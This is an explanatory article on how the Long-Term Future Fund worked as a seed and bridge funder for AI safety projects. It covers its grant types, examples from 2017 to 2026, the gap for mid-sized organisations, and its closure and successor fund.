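# The Long-Term Future Fund as a Seed and Bridge Funder

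## What the fund was and what kinds of grant it made

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a donor-supported fund that made small grants to reduce catastrophic risks, mainly from AI. Its managers often said that it should start new projects or support people through a gap, and that larger funders should then pay for whatever succeeded. This was a default but never a formal rule. Managers described it in grant reports and forum comments, and sometimes disagreed about it.

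In the online discussion of the fund's November 2019 grant round, a reader asked who should support small and medium-sized groups if the LTFF kept to very small projects. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, replied that he thought the "correct pipeline for larger projects" began with LTFF money, which would last until a project had enough of a record for bigger funders to evaluate it easily. He named Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and the donor Ben Delo as examples.

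### The fund and the funders around it

The LTFF was part of EA Funds, a platform where donors give to pooled funds that specialists manage. The donors belong to the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways of doing good. The fund made its first grant in March 2017. Its managers announced its closure on 11 August 2026, and according to EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026), its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, launched the same day. Between 2017 and 2026, according to EA Funds, the LTFF made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of a little over $40,000. In 2019 it paid one mathematician about that much to spend a year moving into AI safety.

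Most of the managers had other jobs, and in December 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund introduced its team as five volunteers. This was partly on principle. In the fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Caleb Parikh, its last lead, wrote that it had chosen to rely on people who worked on grants part-time and spent most of their time running organisations or doing research and policy work. Anyone could apply without an introduction. At first the fund took applications in rounds. In 2021 it switched to accepting them continuously (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021, *July 2021*).

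The fund granted about $1.8 million over three rounds in 2019. For 2020, Asya Bergal, who then chaired the fund, counted 34 grants from 211 applications, worth about $1.3 million (*Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*). Linchuan Zhang (2023), in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, put the 2022 total at about 250 grants worth $10 million. Bergal's figures for the twelve months from March 2022 are similar, with 263 grants from 878 applications and about $9.1 million paid out. The average grant in her figures fell only slightly between the two periods, from about $38,000 to about $35,000, so the fund grew by making many more small grants. It also accepted a larger share of applications, 30% compared with 16% in 2020. Habryka estimated in 2023 that this work took the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff, which leaves less than half a working day per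 application.

Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was the largest funder in the field. One participant on the LTFF's side of the 2023 discussion guessed that its programmes for the long-term future made roughly as many grants as the LTFF, each 10 to 20 times as large. SFF, a smaller but still substantial funder, is backed mainly by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

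The LTFF's managers hoped that Open Philanthropy and SFF would take over funding successful projects, but these funders were also paying for some of the first grants through the LTFF. EA Funds acknowledged that Open Philanthropy had supported EA Funds and shared staff with it, and Bergal worked at Open Philanthropy while chairing the LTFF. Tallinn gave the LTFF $675,000 through SFF in 2021.

### Seed, bridge, upskilling and core funding

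The useful way to tell the kinds of grant apart is to ask what the funder expects when the money runs out.

A **seed grant** is a first or early grant that lets a new project start and produce something that can be judged by the time the grant ends. One example is the LTFF's share in the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Fellowship, a programme to help start new organisations. Josh Jacobson asked for $106,000 to research ways of protecting people's safety and productivity. The programme's committee approved $53,000 immediately and made the other $53,000 depend on a satisfactory progress report after six months. Open Philanthropy paid half of each instalment, so in this case the large funder was involved from the start.

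An **upskilling grant** is a stipend for learning or changing field, and the funder judges it mainly by what the person may do later. EA Funds' *August 2019* (2019) describes a $10,000 grant to Joar Skalse to learn machine learning and so reach productive safety research sooner. It also describes a $23,000 grant to Stag Lynn for a year of "leveling up" technical skills. Alex Zhu, the manager who recommended Lynn's grant, was not yet clear what projects Lynn would pursue, which the funder of a seed project would want to know.

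**Core funding** is continuing support for an organisation's general running costs, year after year. The funder expects to be asked again.

A **bridge grant**, also called interim funding, supports a person or project until an expected job, degree or new source of funding starts. The term covers both a person waiting for an employer and a project waiting for a funder, which are easy to confuse.

Tegan McCaslin's grant of $30,000, in EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019), is a bridge for a person. McCaslin had left AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, and was looking for a research post. Habryka argued that good researchers need "runway while they find the right place", since someone without savings has to take whatever pays soonest. (The fund went on to support McCaslin's independent research twice more, so the far side of a bridge can be further off than it looks.)

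The clearest bridge grant for a project went to Po-Shen Loh, whose app NOVID warned users when an infection was a few steps away in their network of contacts. Ozzie Gooen, a guest manager, thought other funders were a better fit, but they would take some months to decide and NOVID needed a commitment sooner. The LTFF therefore advanced $100,000 against a possible SFF grant. NOVID would keep the first $100,000 of any SFF grant and return the next $100,000 to the LTFF, so a grant of $150,000 would return $50,000.

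The two kinds of bridge grant carry different risks. Many employers might hire a researcher, and none of them has to be a philanthropist, but a project waiting for SFF or Open Philanthropy depends on one or two decisions by large funders. Evidence that bridge grants work well for people would therefore be little help in judging whether projects find a next funder.

### Sorting the grants of spring 2021

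EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) lists 27 grants totaling $1,650,795, including NOVID's advance, with unusually full explanations from the managers. Several of the other grants show how much the definitions cover.

Adam Shimi received $60,000 for a year of independent research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Shimi had finished a doctorate in the theory of distributed computing in 2020 and wanted to join an organisation, but the pandemic had made posts hard to find. Adam Gleave, who wrote up the grant, set a fairly high bar for long independent research because people working alone tend to be less productive. But a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, was mentoring Shimi for about an hour a week, and Gleave concluded that it was reasonable to fund a year's research while Shimi looked for a post.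 The grant was a bridge for an individual, and it also supported some upskilling, since Shimi was changing field.

An $18,000 grant to Toby Bonvoisin covered seven months of a doctorate at Oxford on how respiratory viruses spread in hospitals. The offer had come too late for other sources to fund those months, and the alternatives were a loan or a delay. In its timing this was a clear bridge grant, since the gap had a known length and the degree would already be under way when it ended. But Bergal's reasons were those of an upskilling grant. She did not think the topic was especially valuable for preventing the worst pandemics. She was betting that Bonvoisin would go on to work that was, and arranged a call to find out how likely this seemed.

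The Legal Priorities Project, a young organisation doing academic legal research on the long-term future, received $135,000 to hire two researchers and an operations specialist. Its main output so far was a research agenda. Daniel Eth, another guest manager, was "not completely sold" on its plan to influence policymakers through scholarship, but he thought it plausible enough to try and expected funders to learn from the attempt about the whole area as well as the organisation. This was a seed grant, even though it paid salaries. Core funding also goes mostly to salaries, but it differs from seed funding in how long the funder intends to keep paying.

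The $200,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) to David Krueger served as both seed and bridge funding. Krueger had just joined the Cambridge faculty and was setting up an AI safety group. Many deadlines for student funding had passed before the appointment, and the host laboratory had only about two graphics processors per student. The LTFF expected the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) to want to support the group too, and arranged for the first $120,000 of any SFF grant to Krueger to go back to the LTFF.

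Under these terms, Krueger would receive no additional money until SFF had awarded more than $120,000, whereas NOVID kept SFF's first $100,000. The LTFF would still pay at least $80,000 of the Krueger grant, however much SFF awarded. Gleave described this as a fair sharing of costs, which is a weaker idea than handing a project on to another funder, since funders can share costs without either committing to support the project later.

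Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that was already running several programmes, is harder to classify. The LTFF gave it $70,000 for work on global security, forecasting and public communication. This was 25% of the roughly $280,000 it had requested, and Bergal guessed that a quarter was the fund's "fair share" given the organisation's other funding opportunities. The grant resembles core funding because it paid a fixed share of the organisation's staff budget. It also resembles a seed grant to a new team within an older organisation, because Bergal evaluated the new team for long-term work as if its members were separate independent researchers, and wanted to pay for a year of their time "to see what they produced". Which description fits better depends on what the fund would have done a year later.

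Amon Elders received $250,000 for a doctorate in computer science, the largest grant of the round and well above what the Legal Priorities Project got for three staff. Gleave was usually wary of paying for doctorates because of adverse selection. Most strong candidates can get money from universities or governments, so the people who apply to a small fund include many whom better-informed funders have turned down. Elders, however, was ineligible for most of that money as a foreign student in Britain after Brexit, and ended up with five offers. This was an upskilling grant but not a bridge grant, because the LTFF was paying for the degree itself and no other funder was expected to step in along the way. Small early grants at the LTFF usually came with short commitments, but not always.

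The LTFF funded the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a university programme, after a larger funder had, the reverse of the expected order. Open Philanthropy was already funding the programme and wanted it to have a more diverse set of supporters, so the LTFF added $60,000 of general-purpose money.

### How the fund came to specialise

The fund's first grant would have fit its later norm. EA Funds' *March 2017* (2017) reports that Nick Beckstead, who then ran the LTFF alone, gave the new Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative $14,838, all the money the fund had. Beckstead described himself as "a natural first funder" for such new endeavours.

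The next year, by contrast, the fund's grants were far from seed funding. EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018) reports that Beckstead divided about $917,000 of LTFF money among four established organisations: MIRI; the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning; the careers charity 80,000 Hours; and the Centre for Effective Altruism. He thought a lack of money was holding back their work much less than it had before, and suggested they use the grants to save staff time, for example by paying for better electronics or childcare.

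A team of managers took over later in 2018. At first they supposed, in EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018), that 40% of the money might go to smaller projects and 60% to established organisations. They quickly moved away from this mix in the rounds that followed.

| Payout | Total paid by the fund | To established organisations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | $917,002 | $917,002 | 100% |
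| November 2018 | $95,500 | $50,000 | 52% |
| March 2019 | $875,150 | $250,000 | 29% |
| August 2019 | $415,697 | none | 0% |
| November 2019 | $471,000 | none | 0% |

The change was less deliberate than it looks from the zeros. In August 2019 the managers recommended another $150,000 for CFAR, but the fund did not pay it.

The managers' reasons for the earlier grants also varied. In November 2018 they gave only $10,000 to Ought, a nonprofit testing alignment ideas in real applications, because hiring limited it more than money did. They meant the grant partly as a signal of the sort of organisation they liked. They gave Ought $50,000 the following spring, when it wanted to depend less on its two main funders. MIRI also got $50,000 that spring, a small grant because Habryka judged its finances sound.

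CFAR's unrestricted $150,000 grant in the same round was formally core funding, but Habryka argued for it as bridge funding. CFAR had skipped its usual fundraiser while it investigated its own mistakes involving a community dispute panel, and without a grant it might have had to lay off staff. Habryka doubted whether its workshops would stay as good after so many early staff had left. He chose an amount that would keep CFAR from having to do anything drastic before the next round, when he hoped to know more.

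By the time readers were discussing the November 2019 round, Habryka was describing the pipeline as the right one, for reasons involving both the other funders and the LTFF's own donors. The fund still made exceptions. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported that in late 2021 it gave $50,000 in general support to the Center for Election Science, which campaigns for a different voting method in American elections and had already won ballot initiatives in two cities. But when the fund invited applications for its first round of 2025, it said it frequently funded research projects, independent researchers and writers, early-stage organisations, event organisers and people changing career.

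## The case for leaving core funding to larger funders

In 2019, Habryka described a pipeline in which the LTFF funds a project until larger funders can easily evaluate it. This is mostly a claim about information, and it does not by itself explain why the LTFF should then stop. A funder that has watched a project from the beginning knows more about it than any newcomer, which seems like a reason to keep funding it.

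The managers gave their reasons in the 2019 discussion and in a public question-and-answer session a year later (Long-Term Future Fund, 2020). Most of these reasons depended on circumstances that later changed. Larger funders rarely made small grants, so small projects had no other source of funding. Part-time managers could judge a person or a small project but not an organisation spending $1 million a year. The fund had too little money to support organisations for long. Donors gave to the fund to reach projects they could not find themselves.

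### Whether anyone else makes small grants

In 2020 Habryka wrote that Open Philanthropy very rarely made grants smaller than about $300,000. Many private donors also disliked giving to individuals and new groups, because these often lacked charity status and the gifts were not tax-deductible. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which ran the legal side of the LTFF's grants, had found a way to make such gifts deductible. Habryka added that without Open Philanthropy or SFF, much more of the LTFF's money would go to established organisations. His preference for small grants was therefore largely a response to what other funders did.

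The $300,000 floor was never absolute. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* describes a grant from early 2020 that let Cecil Abungu, who had worked on constitutional law, spend a year moving into AI governance research. A year's support for one person would normally cost far less than $300,000. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker later said that one of its teams made many grants under $100,000, far more than its other teams did.

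Large funders avoid small grants partly because they are short of staff, and the pressure on staff has grown as the funders have had more money to give. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, expected the organisation to make about $1 billion of AI grants that year. A new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. At the LTFF's average grant of about $40,000, that would mean 750 grants, or three every working day. Coefficient Giving had also closed an open call for proposals so that its staff could spend more time finding founders for projects it wanted to exist.

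Zhang restated the case for the LTFF in December 2024, arguing that Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants still tended to range from the high hundreds of thousands of dollars to the low millions, and that other programmes were often short-lived or had large minimums. Zhang thought the LTFF needed well over $1 million a year to do its job, since $1 million paid for only about ten person-years of work.

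Some of Zhang's reasons were unrelated to grant size. AI companies pay for a large part of technical safety research, and Zhang wanted some researchers to have other funding so that they could criticise the companies freely. The LTFF was also more willing than most funders to risk bad publicity. These reasons are hard to reconcile with a pipeline that passes projects to larger funders. If a larger funder avoids a project because it is controversial, a good track record may not change its mind, and the LTFF must then keep paying or let the project close. Zhang even expected some work to move in the other direction, with the LTFF taking it over in fields that Open Philanthropy was leaving.

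Parikh reported in the Long-Term Future Fund's closing announcement that by August 2026 other funders had set up high-volume programmes for technical safety, career transitions, policy and field-building. Coefficient Giving, for example, supports people changing career. It accepts applications all year from individuals at any career stage, for graduate study, unpaid internships or independent study, and aims to answer within six weeks. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, makes many small grants. An early announcement, *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*, reported 77 grants averaging about $650. By late November 2026, BlueDot's *Grants* listed 1,473 grants of all kinds, well above the number the LTFF made in nine years.

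| BlueDot programme | Size of grant | Grants made | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid | up to $20,000 | 1,359 | $4.3 million | about $3,200 |
| Career transition | $20,000–$200,000 | 84 | $5.3 million | about $63,000 |
| Media | $20,000–$200,000 | 11 | $803,000 | about $73,000 |
| Seed | $20,000–$200,000 | 19 | $1.5 million | about $79,000 |

Most of these grants were too small to replace the LTFF's. The career transition grants are a close substitute for its upskilling grants, with more supervision. BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* asks recipients to work full-time on the transition, send weekly progress updates and return any unspent money if they find a full-time job. But only 19 of BlueDot's grants were seed grants for new projects and organisations.

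Small research projects and new organisations have fewer places to apply. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* offers everything from small grants for individuals to several years' support for organisations, but it is mainly for training, events and communication rather than research. UC Santa Cruz's summary of the programme, *Open call*, puts the average grant at around $300,000. Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals, AI Safety Grant* came closest to the LTFF's range, offering individuals and organisations between $10,000 and more than $300,000 from a pool of about $5 million a year.

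Other calls start higher. Astralis Foundation expected most grants from its autumn 2026 call, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, to fall between $100,000 and $2 million, and the forecasting team at Coefficient Giving gave a typical range of $100,000 to $1 million for projects using AI to improve reasoning. Larger funders do now look for projects that barely exist, and Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, from September 2026, calls for founders to launch ambitious safety initiatives. But someone who needs $40,000 to find out whether an idea justifies founding anything is in much the same position as in 2020, though they have a few more places to apply.

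### What part-time managers can judge

Habryka worried about how the LTFF would evaluate a new organisation that it had funded and that then grew to a budget of $1 million a year. He did not think the managers could assess its work well enough to justify giving it $1 million every year, or even $500,000. They scored each application from −5 to +5 and funded those whose average score was high enough. This suited small projects, because the managers knew many people and could gather references quickly. Habryka thought it also worked for established organisations that other funders were already examining, since the LTFF could talk to those funders.

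The difficulty was therefore limited to organisations that had grown large without anyone else evaluating them. A successful LTFF project would become such an organisation if no larger funder took an interest.

Adam Gleave agreed that the process was too light for large grants but was more optimistic about changing it. He suggested that the LTFF could split into one team for small grants and another for large ones, or that EA Funds could create a separate fund for established organisations. He thought there were enough good candidates for manager and that the main obstacle was coordinating a larger group. He also wrote that the LTFF would be happy to be a new organisation's largest funder for several years if the budget allowed, which would amount to core funding. Habryka replied that the fund could grow into this role, but he thought it was more likely to invest in more early-stage expertise.

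The fund's later figures give Gleave some support. At 2022–23 rates, the fund read about 48 applications and made about 14 grants to give away $500,000. On Habryka's 2023 estimate of the fund's staffing, that took about four working weeks, which would be a fair amount of time to spend examining one organisation. Lack of skill was probably a harder problem than lack of time. Habryka said that judging organisations took somewhat different skills from judging people, and that the managers were better at judging people, though they would retrain if organisational grants became more important.

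The fund missed some grants because of this weakness. Gleave wanted the managers to work more closely with about 10% of applicants, especially organisations that would rely on the LTFF for a large part of their budget. In around a third of these cases, the managers had turned the applicant down because they were not excited about the organisation's current direction. Gleave thought these organisations could be good opportunities for a funder with time to advise them.

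### What $500,000 would have displaced

Funding three organisations at $500,000 each a year would cost $1.5 million. The LTFF was spending about that much annually when Habryka made this calculation in 2020, so supporting them would have left almost nothing for other grants. In 2022 the fund gave out about $10 million, and the same three organisations would have taken 15% of it.

If the budget had been the main obstacle, the LTFF should have made larger grants as it grew. In the 2019 discussion, Ozzie Gooen suggested that the fund might start moving to larger things at about $4 million a year. The fund passed that level, but its average grant became slightly smaller.

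The value of the small grants displaced is a better measure of what the fund would give up by providing core funding. One grant of $500,000 would have replaced about eight grants at the May 2021 average of about $61,000, or 14 at the 2022–23 average. The fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023) gives some idea of how good those grants would have been, using invented but representative examples. With $1 million to spend over six months, the fund would still pay $120,000 for a researcher with a doctorate in machine learning to spend a year on a new way of studying the inner workings of AI models. With $7.5 million, it would also pay $85,000 for a computer science graduate to switch to a more theoretical kind of safety research, after an earlier upskilling grant had produced no substantial results.

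The second example was near the fund's standard until November 2022. At that time, giving up half a dozen such grants to keep a sound organisation running for a year could easily have been worthwhile. By August 2023, donations had fallen, applications had improved, and the managers had raised the score they required from 2.0 to 2.9. The fund had roughly $1 million in reserves and firm pledges for the next six months. A single $500,000 grant would have taken half of that and displaced some of the best applications.

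This suggests that instability was a better reason than size for the LTFF to avoid core funding. The fund said it evened out its spending over months but generally did not save a good year's donations for a bad one, so an organisation with permanent staff would have taken a considerable risk by depending on it. About 40% of the fund's money had also historically come from Open Philanthropy.

Gooen questioned whether small grants were the better use of money. Gooen preferred to fund an organisation to hire someone rather than pay that person to work alone, because an organisation can offer mentors, specialised knowledge and a reputation. Groups that pass on grants to others have similar advantages over a general fund. But Gooen accepted that other funders might neglect individuals so much that supporting them was still worthwhile.

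Gleave shared these doubts about working alone, but thought most AI safety organisations could grow by only 10–30% a year while still giving new staff proper mentoring. Extra money would not quickly create many more posts, and there were already more talented people than places. Gleave saw the LTFF's individual grants partly as a way to support these people while organisations grew, and expected these grants' share of the fund to fall eventually. If the shortage of mentors was as severe as Gleave believed, it justified small grants to individuals even when the LTFF had plenty of money.

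### What donors want from a fund

Larks, who writes an annual review of AI safety charities under that name, objected when the LTFF gave over a quarter of its money to major organisations. Larks argued that many donors can evaluate a large organisation that openly asks for donations, and that they give to the LTFF to reach smaller projects they cannot find or support directly. In Larks's view, these donors will regard the fund's grants to large organisations as a mild "tax" if they would have chosen different ones. Habryka found this argument reasonably compelling, though it was not his main reason for preferring small projects.

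Gooen replied that Larks was an unusually diligent donor, and that most people who give similar amounts know less about the field and might want a dedicated team to choose organisations for them too. The LTFF's 2020 survey supports Gooen. Gleave reported that many donors were disappointed to find that the fund did not support work on climate change, and that others were surprised by how many of its grants concerned AI. Donors who did not know the fund's main subject were probably not using it to fill carefully identified gaps in their own giving.

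Jonas Vollmer, then head of EA Funds, saw significant demand for a second fund that would support established institutes and require less trust from donors. But he expected its money to be largely interchangeable with Open Philanthropy's. If the new fund gave an institute another $100,000, Open Philanthropy could give it $100,000 less and spend the money elsewhere. This is a stronger argument for the norm than Larks's because it doesn't depend on how much donors know. It applies only where a large funder would otherwise have paid, so it is not a reason to withhold core funding from an organisation that large funders have passed over.

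### Accepting failure

The managers expected many of their grants to fail. Gleave described this as hits-based giving, in which a few great successes make up for many disappointments. Employers tend to avoid candidates they are unsure about, because dismissing people harms morale and trial periods take up supervisors' time. A grant for a few months of independent work lets these candidates build a record that employers can judge. The LTFF should therefore set a higher standard for renewals than for first grants, since by the time of renewal it can see whether the work is succeeding.

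Being willing to accept failure is a good reason to make small first grants, but it does not show that other funders should pay for the projects that succeed. Habryka's argument for that drew on venture capital. He liked the idea of the LTFF specialising in something like venture funding, with other funders stepping in once projects were more established.

The comparison has limits. An early investor in a company owns part of it and gains when it grows, but the LTFF received nothing back from its successes and had to raise money for new grants from donors. Start-ups can also approach many later investors. Gleave considered copying the "demo days" where start-ups present to them, but was not sure there were enough potential funders to make them worthwhile. The LTFF sometimes forwarded applications to other funders, but had no systematic way of helping grantees find their next source of money.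 Habryka admitted that this left a lot of unnecessary uncertainty, and was trying to get better at predicting which projects other funders would support in the long term.

### What the closure means for the model

In 2020 Habryka had treated the managers' limited time as a weakness. Parikh, giving his own reasons for closing the fund and not necessarily the other managers', thought that full-time grantmakers lose touch with the work they fund and find it hard to develop deep views of their own. He believed that AI safety needed more people who notice important ideas that others have missed, more than it needed more hours for reading applications. Both may be right, since someone who runs a research group can be good at spotting a promising newcomer and still have no time to examine a million-dollar budget.

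The legal arrangements had also become a burden. In 2020, one of the LTFF's advantages over private donors was that it could pay individuals and groups without charity status. By 2026, according to the Long-Term Future Fund, many of the grants that had most excited its managers were also creating the most legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism. These included grants to individuals, to companies and for work close to policy. Parikh noticed that he was changing what he would consider to suit the charity's operations.

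Some managers had also found other work they considered more useful. Habryka had started Lightcone Commons, a platform where evaluators rank projects and funders choose which evaluators to follow. When several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. The first round was expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million from donors including Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation is Coefficient Giving's main funder. With applicants' agreement, the LTFF transferred almost all its applications to the platform. It planned to spend most of its remaining $3.7 million through the platform and on its existing applicants.

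Lightcone Commons lets large donors help pay for a project's first grant without investigating it themselves. If it works well, small projects will no longer need a small funder to introduce them to larger ones, and the pipeline that Habryka described in 2019 will lose much of its purpose.

The Transformative AI Fund (TAIF) is a bet that a specialised early funder is still useful. In its launch post, EA Funds argues that many programmes now train people, but few help to start the organisations that could employ them. BlueDot's grants fit this pattern, with 84 for career transitions and 19 for seed funding. EA Funds also expects far more philanthropic money to reach the field soon, and worries that too few organisations will be able to use it. A first grant of $25,000 can determine whether someone tests an idea, and larger funders can only support organisations that already exist.

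TAIF has a full-time team, which should ease Habryka's old concern about evaluating larger grants. But it began with only about $1 million, so his concern about money applies here too. The fund expects most grants to be below $150,000 and few to exceed $300,000, and it plans none above about $1 million for the foreseeable future. It says it is keeping grants small because institutional funders already serve established organisations well. In 2020, Habryka put Open Philanthropy's usual minimum at roughly the same $300,000.

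## Projects too big for the fund and too small for larger funders

Habryka's pipeline depends on a larger funder noticing a promising project, finding time to evaluate it and deciding to pay for it. He did not expect this to happen every time. In the discussion of the fund's November 2019 grants, he said that Open Philanthropy and other large funders were unlikely to support organisations with two to six employees because these were too small to be worth their attention. These mid-stage projects are past their first trial but too small or unproven for a large funder's usual grant.

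Two rules of thumb help to explain why the gap fell at about that size. Open Philanthropy rarely gave less than about $300,000, and Ozzie Gooen said in the discussion that it generally provided at most half of an organisation's revenue. An organisation therefore needed a budget of about $600,000 for even a small Open Philanthropy grant to stay within that limit. That would pay for about six people for a year, by Zhang's later estimate that $1 million pays for about ten person-years. Open Philanthropy made exceptions, so this explanation is only approximate. But an organisation that reached this size still had to find another $300,000 a year elsewhere, and Gooen said it was not always clear who should provide it.

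### Why so few mid-sized organisations applied

Gooen was close to about seven effective altruism organisations with 3 to 40 staff, and around half seemed frustrated with their funding. Gooen also knew of several that received very little from Open Philanthropy and similar funders, or only one-off grants with no clear sign of what would follow.

This evidence is thin, and Gooen was reluctant to rely on anonymous anecdotes. Half of seven is three or four organisations, some of which may be much larger than the ones Habryka had in mind. An organisation can also be frustrated with its funders and still have enough money. The one-off grants matter more for the pipeline, because a project that wins a single grant from a large funder appears to have graduated but may have to look for funding again a year later.

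After the two had talked privately, Habryka wrote that few medium-sized organisations applied to the LTFF and that their applications, except for Rethink Priorities', could not compete with those from individuals and smaller projects. He also said that the fund had supported a significant fraction of the medium-sized applicants, including CFAR and AI Safety Camp, a programme in which newcomers try out safety research. He was willing to fund some organisations of two to six people for longer, but had not yet found any that excited him, except possibly the Topos Institute, a research group.

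A gap could have existed even if few organisations applied. Gooen knew the field well and still had the impression that the LTFF might be limited to very small projects. An organisation with the same impression would not have applied. The fund's staff recognised this problem with pandemic work. Few people applied for it, and in the fund's 2020 question session Jonas Vollmer worried that giving pandemics less emphasis on its web page would reduce the number further.

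Other organisations may never have been founded. A participant in the 2020 session said that scarce funding encouraged founders to build organisations that are efficient when small, and that they had done so themselves. A founder whose idea works well only at a large scale has to trust that a large funder will be interested later, and at the time there seemed to be only one. The participant's example was an engineering organisation to manage data on biological risks, in a category that might use $10 million to $100 million a year.

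Gleave agreed that several large funders would help. But he still saw the shortage of mentors as a limit, and doubted that better use of senior researchers' time could more than double the rate of growth. His objection is strong for research groups but weaker for the engineering organisation in the example, which could hire people who already had the skills.

### Why larger funders did not take projects over

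The LTFF had no systematic way of finding further funding for its grantees, as Gleave had acknowledged, and it seldom passed applications on. Between January 2022 and April 2023, it recommended more than 300 grants and referred two to other funders for evaluation. Those two totaled about $501,000, so they were far larger than its usual grants.

Open Philanthropy also had few people to evaluate these projects. In the September 2023 discussion that Zhang hosted, Bergal said that only one person at Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra, worked full-time on technical AI safety grants. Habryka expected that most LTFF grantees, if they applied to Open Philanthropy, would either wait many months or quickly hear that it had no time to consider them and that they should try funders such as the LTFF.

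Bergal was working for both the LTFF and Open Philanthropy, but another LTFF team member wrote that this had helped less than one might expect. Open Philanthropy did not seem to want to commit to evaluating applications that the LTFF liked but could not afford. The two funders were working out how to share applications so that Open Philanthropy could look at some of them without having to check them all.

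Bergal estimated that only about 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants overlapped with applicants to Open Philanthropy's programmes. Most of the others had probably never asked Open Philanthropy for funding. At the time, it had no open application for technical safety research, although it funded some researchers it found in other ways. Many were also individuals who next needed a job rather than another grant. But the low overlap is a problem for the pipeline, since a larger funder cannot take over a project it has never considered.

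### What other funders infer from a refusal

A project that has failed to raise more money may also look worse to the next funder. Zhang, writing as Linch in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023), warned that other grantmakers sometimes have a reason for not funding a fairly well-known project. Gleave was wary of funding doctorates because of the same problem, adverse selection. Most of Zhang's examples came from work at the LTFF, and in many cases another funder or a private donor had later paid for the project.

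Bergal, however, said that Open Philanthropy's grantmakers were so short of time that she would not draw strong conclusions about a project's value just because they had not funded it.

Both can be right, because a missing grant is stronger evidence against a project when the funder is more likely to have examined it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a group of mid-stage projects are strong, and that a large funder supports 80% of the strong ones it examines and 20% of the weak ones. If it examines every project, only 20% of those it leaves unfunded are strong. If it examines one in ten, about 48% of the unfunded projects are strong, close to the original half. Bergal's description of Open Philanthropy in 2023 is much closer to the second case.

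It is sensible for a new funder to ask whether anyone has looked at the project and what they found. The LTFF sometimes did this. According to Zhang, when Open Philanthropy had already funded or rejected a project in a technical area it knew well, such as biosecurity, the LTFF might ask for a quick explanation.

### The fund's own reliance on Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022 and also covered the whole operating budget of EA Funds. This made it harder for the LTFF to help mid-stage organisations. Zhang believed that Open Philanthropy did not want to fund an organisation both directly and through the LTFF, so the LTFF's managers spent less time evaluating organisations that Open Philanthropy already supported. An organisation that received half its budget from Open Philanthropy therefore had less chance of getting the rest from the LTFF.

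Such an organisation could also gain nothing from a second funder's grant if a large funder reduced its own grant by the same amount. Someone on the EA Forum reported that Open Philanthropy had done this. Bergal could not identify the project, but agreed that a funder that has agreed to support something should not cut its grant by the full amount that other funders give.

In August 2023, Caleb Parikh announced that EA Funds and Open Philanthropy would separate. Bergal would step down as the LTFF's chair, and EA Funds was unlikely to let another Open Philanthropy employee lead one of its funds. Both organisations hoped the separation would make small and medium-sized projects less dependent on a single funder and make people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy. For six months, Open Philanthropy would give the LTFF $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million, instead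 of making a fixed grant.

Parikh expected donations of about $120,000 a month. The match would add two dollars for each dollar donated, giving the fund $360,000 a month, but the fund believed it could spend $1 million a month on good projects. The shortfall was $640,000 a month, or $3.84 million over the six months. Parikh calculated that another $213,000 a month in donations, once matched, would cover it.

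This calculation left out the limit on the match. Total donations of $333,000 a month would have required $4 million in matching money over six months, $500,000 more than Open Philanthropy had offered. To reach $6 million, the fund therefore needed $2.5 million from donors, or about $417,000 a month, roughly three and a half times what Parikh expected.

Donors had used up the LTFF's match by 21 December 2023, more than a month before the deadline. They must have given at least $1.75 million, compared with the $720,000 that Parikh had forecast for the full six months. With the match, this made $5.25 million in less than five months, enough to provide the $1 million a month that the fund had wanted. The EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund with the same offer, had used only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million.

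Open Philanthropy had not promised to continue matching donations after that. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide to the field from a platform for public grant applications, reports that the LTFF's recorded grants fell from around $5–6 million a year through 2024 to $1.2 million in 2025. The end of the match, the managers' other work and the legal difficulties that Parikh later described may all have contributed. At the 2025 level, the LTFF could have done little for an organisation that needed $500,000 a year.

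### Whether the gap remains

Several funders now make grants of the size a team of two to six people needs, but most attach conditions that exclude some mid-stage projects. The table mainly uses Manifund's figures and takes the terms of the governance call from Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*.

| Source of money | Size of grant | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot seed grants | $20,000–$200,000 over 6–12 months | New projects and organisations |
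| Transformative AI Fund | Usually up to $150,000, rarely above $300,000 | Early-stage work and new projects |
| SFF, 2025 | Average of about $390,000 | Grants mostly follow its funding rounds |
| SFF, 2026 main round | Average of about $549,000 | Applications closed in April |
| Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind | From $200,000 | Founders of new organisations |
| Coefficient Giving's AI governance call | Typically $200,000–$2 million a year | Closed in 2026 |

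The governance call, now closed, would have suited a mid-stage organisation best because it offered general support for one or two years and accepted applicants from anywhere. Coefficient Giving ended it so its staff could look for founders. Project Tailwind has the same minimum grant and calls grants of $200,000 to $2 million "pre-seed" funding, but it is for people starting something new. A four-person group that has worked for three years may be too established for this programme and still too small to attract much attention from Coefficient Giving's grantmakers.

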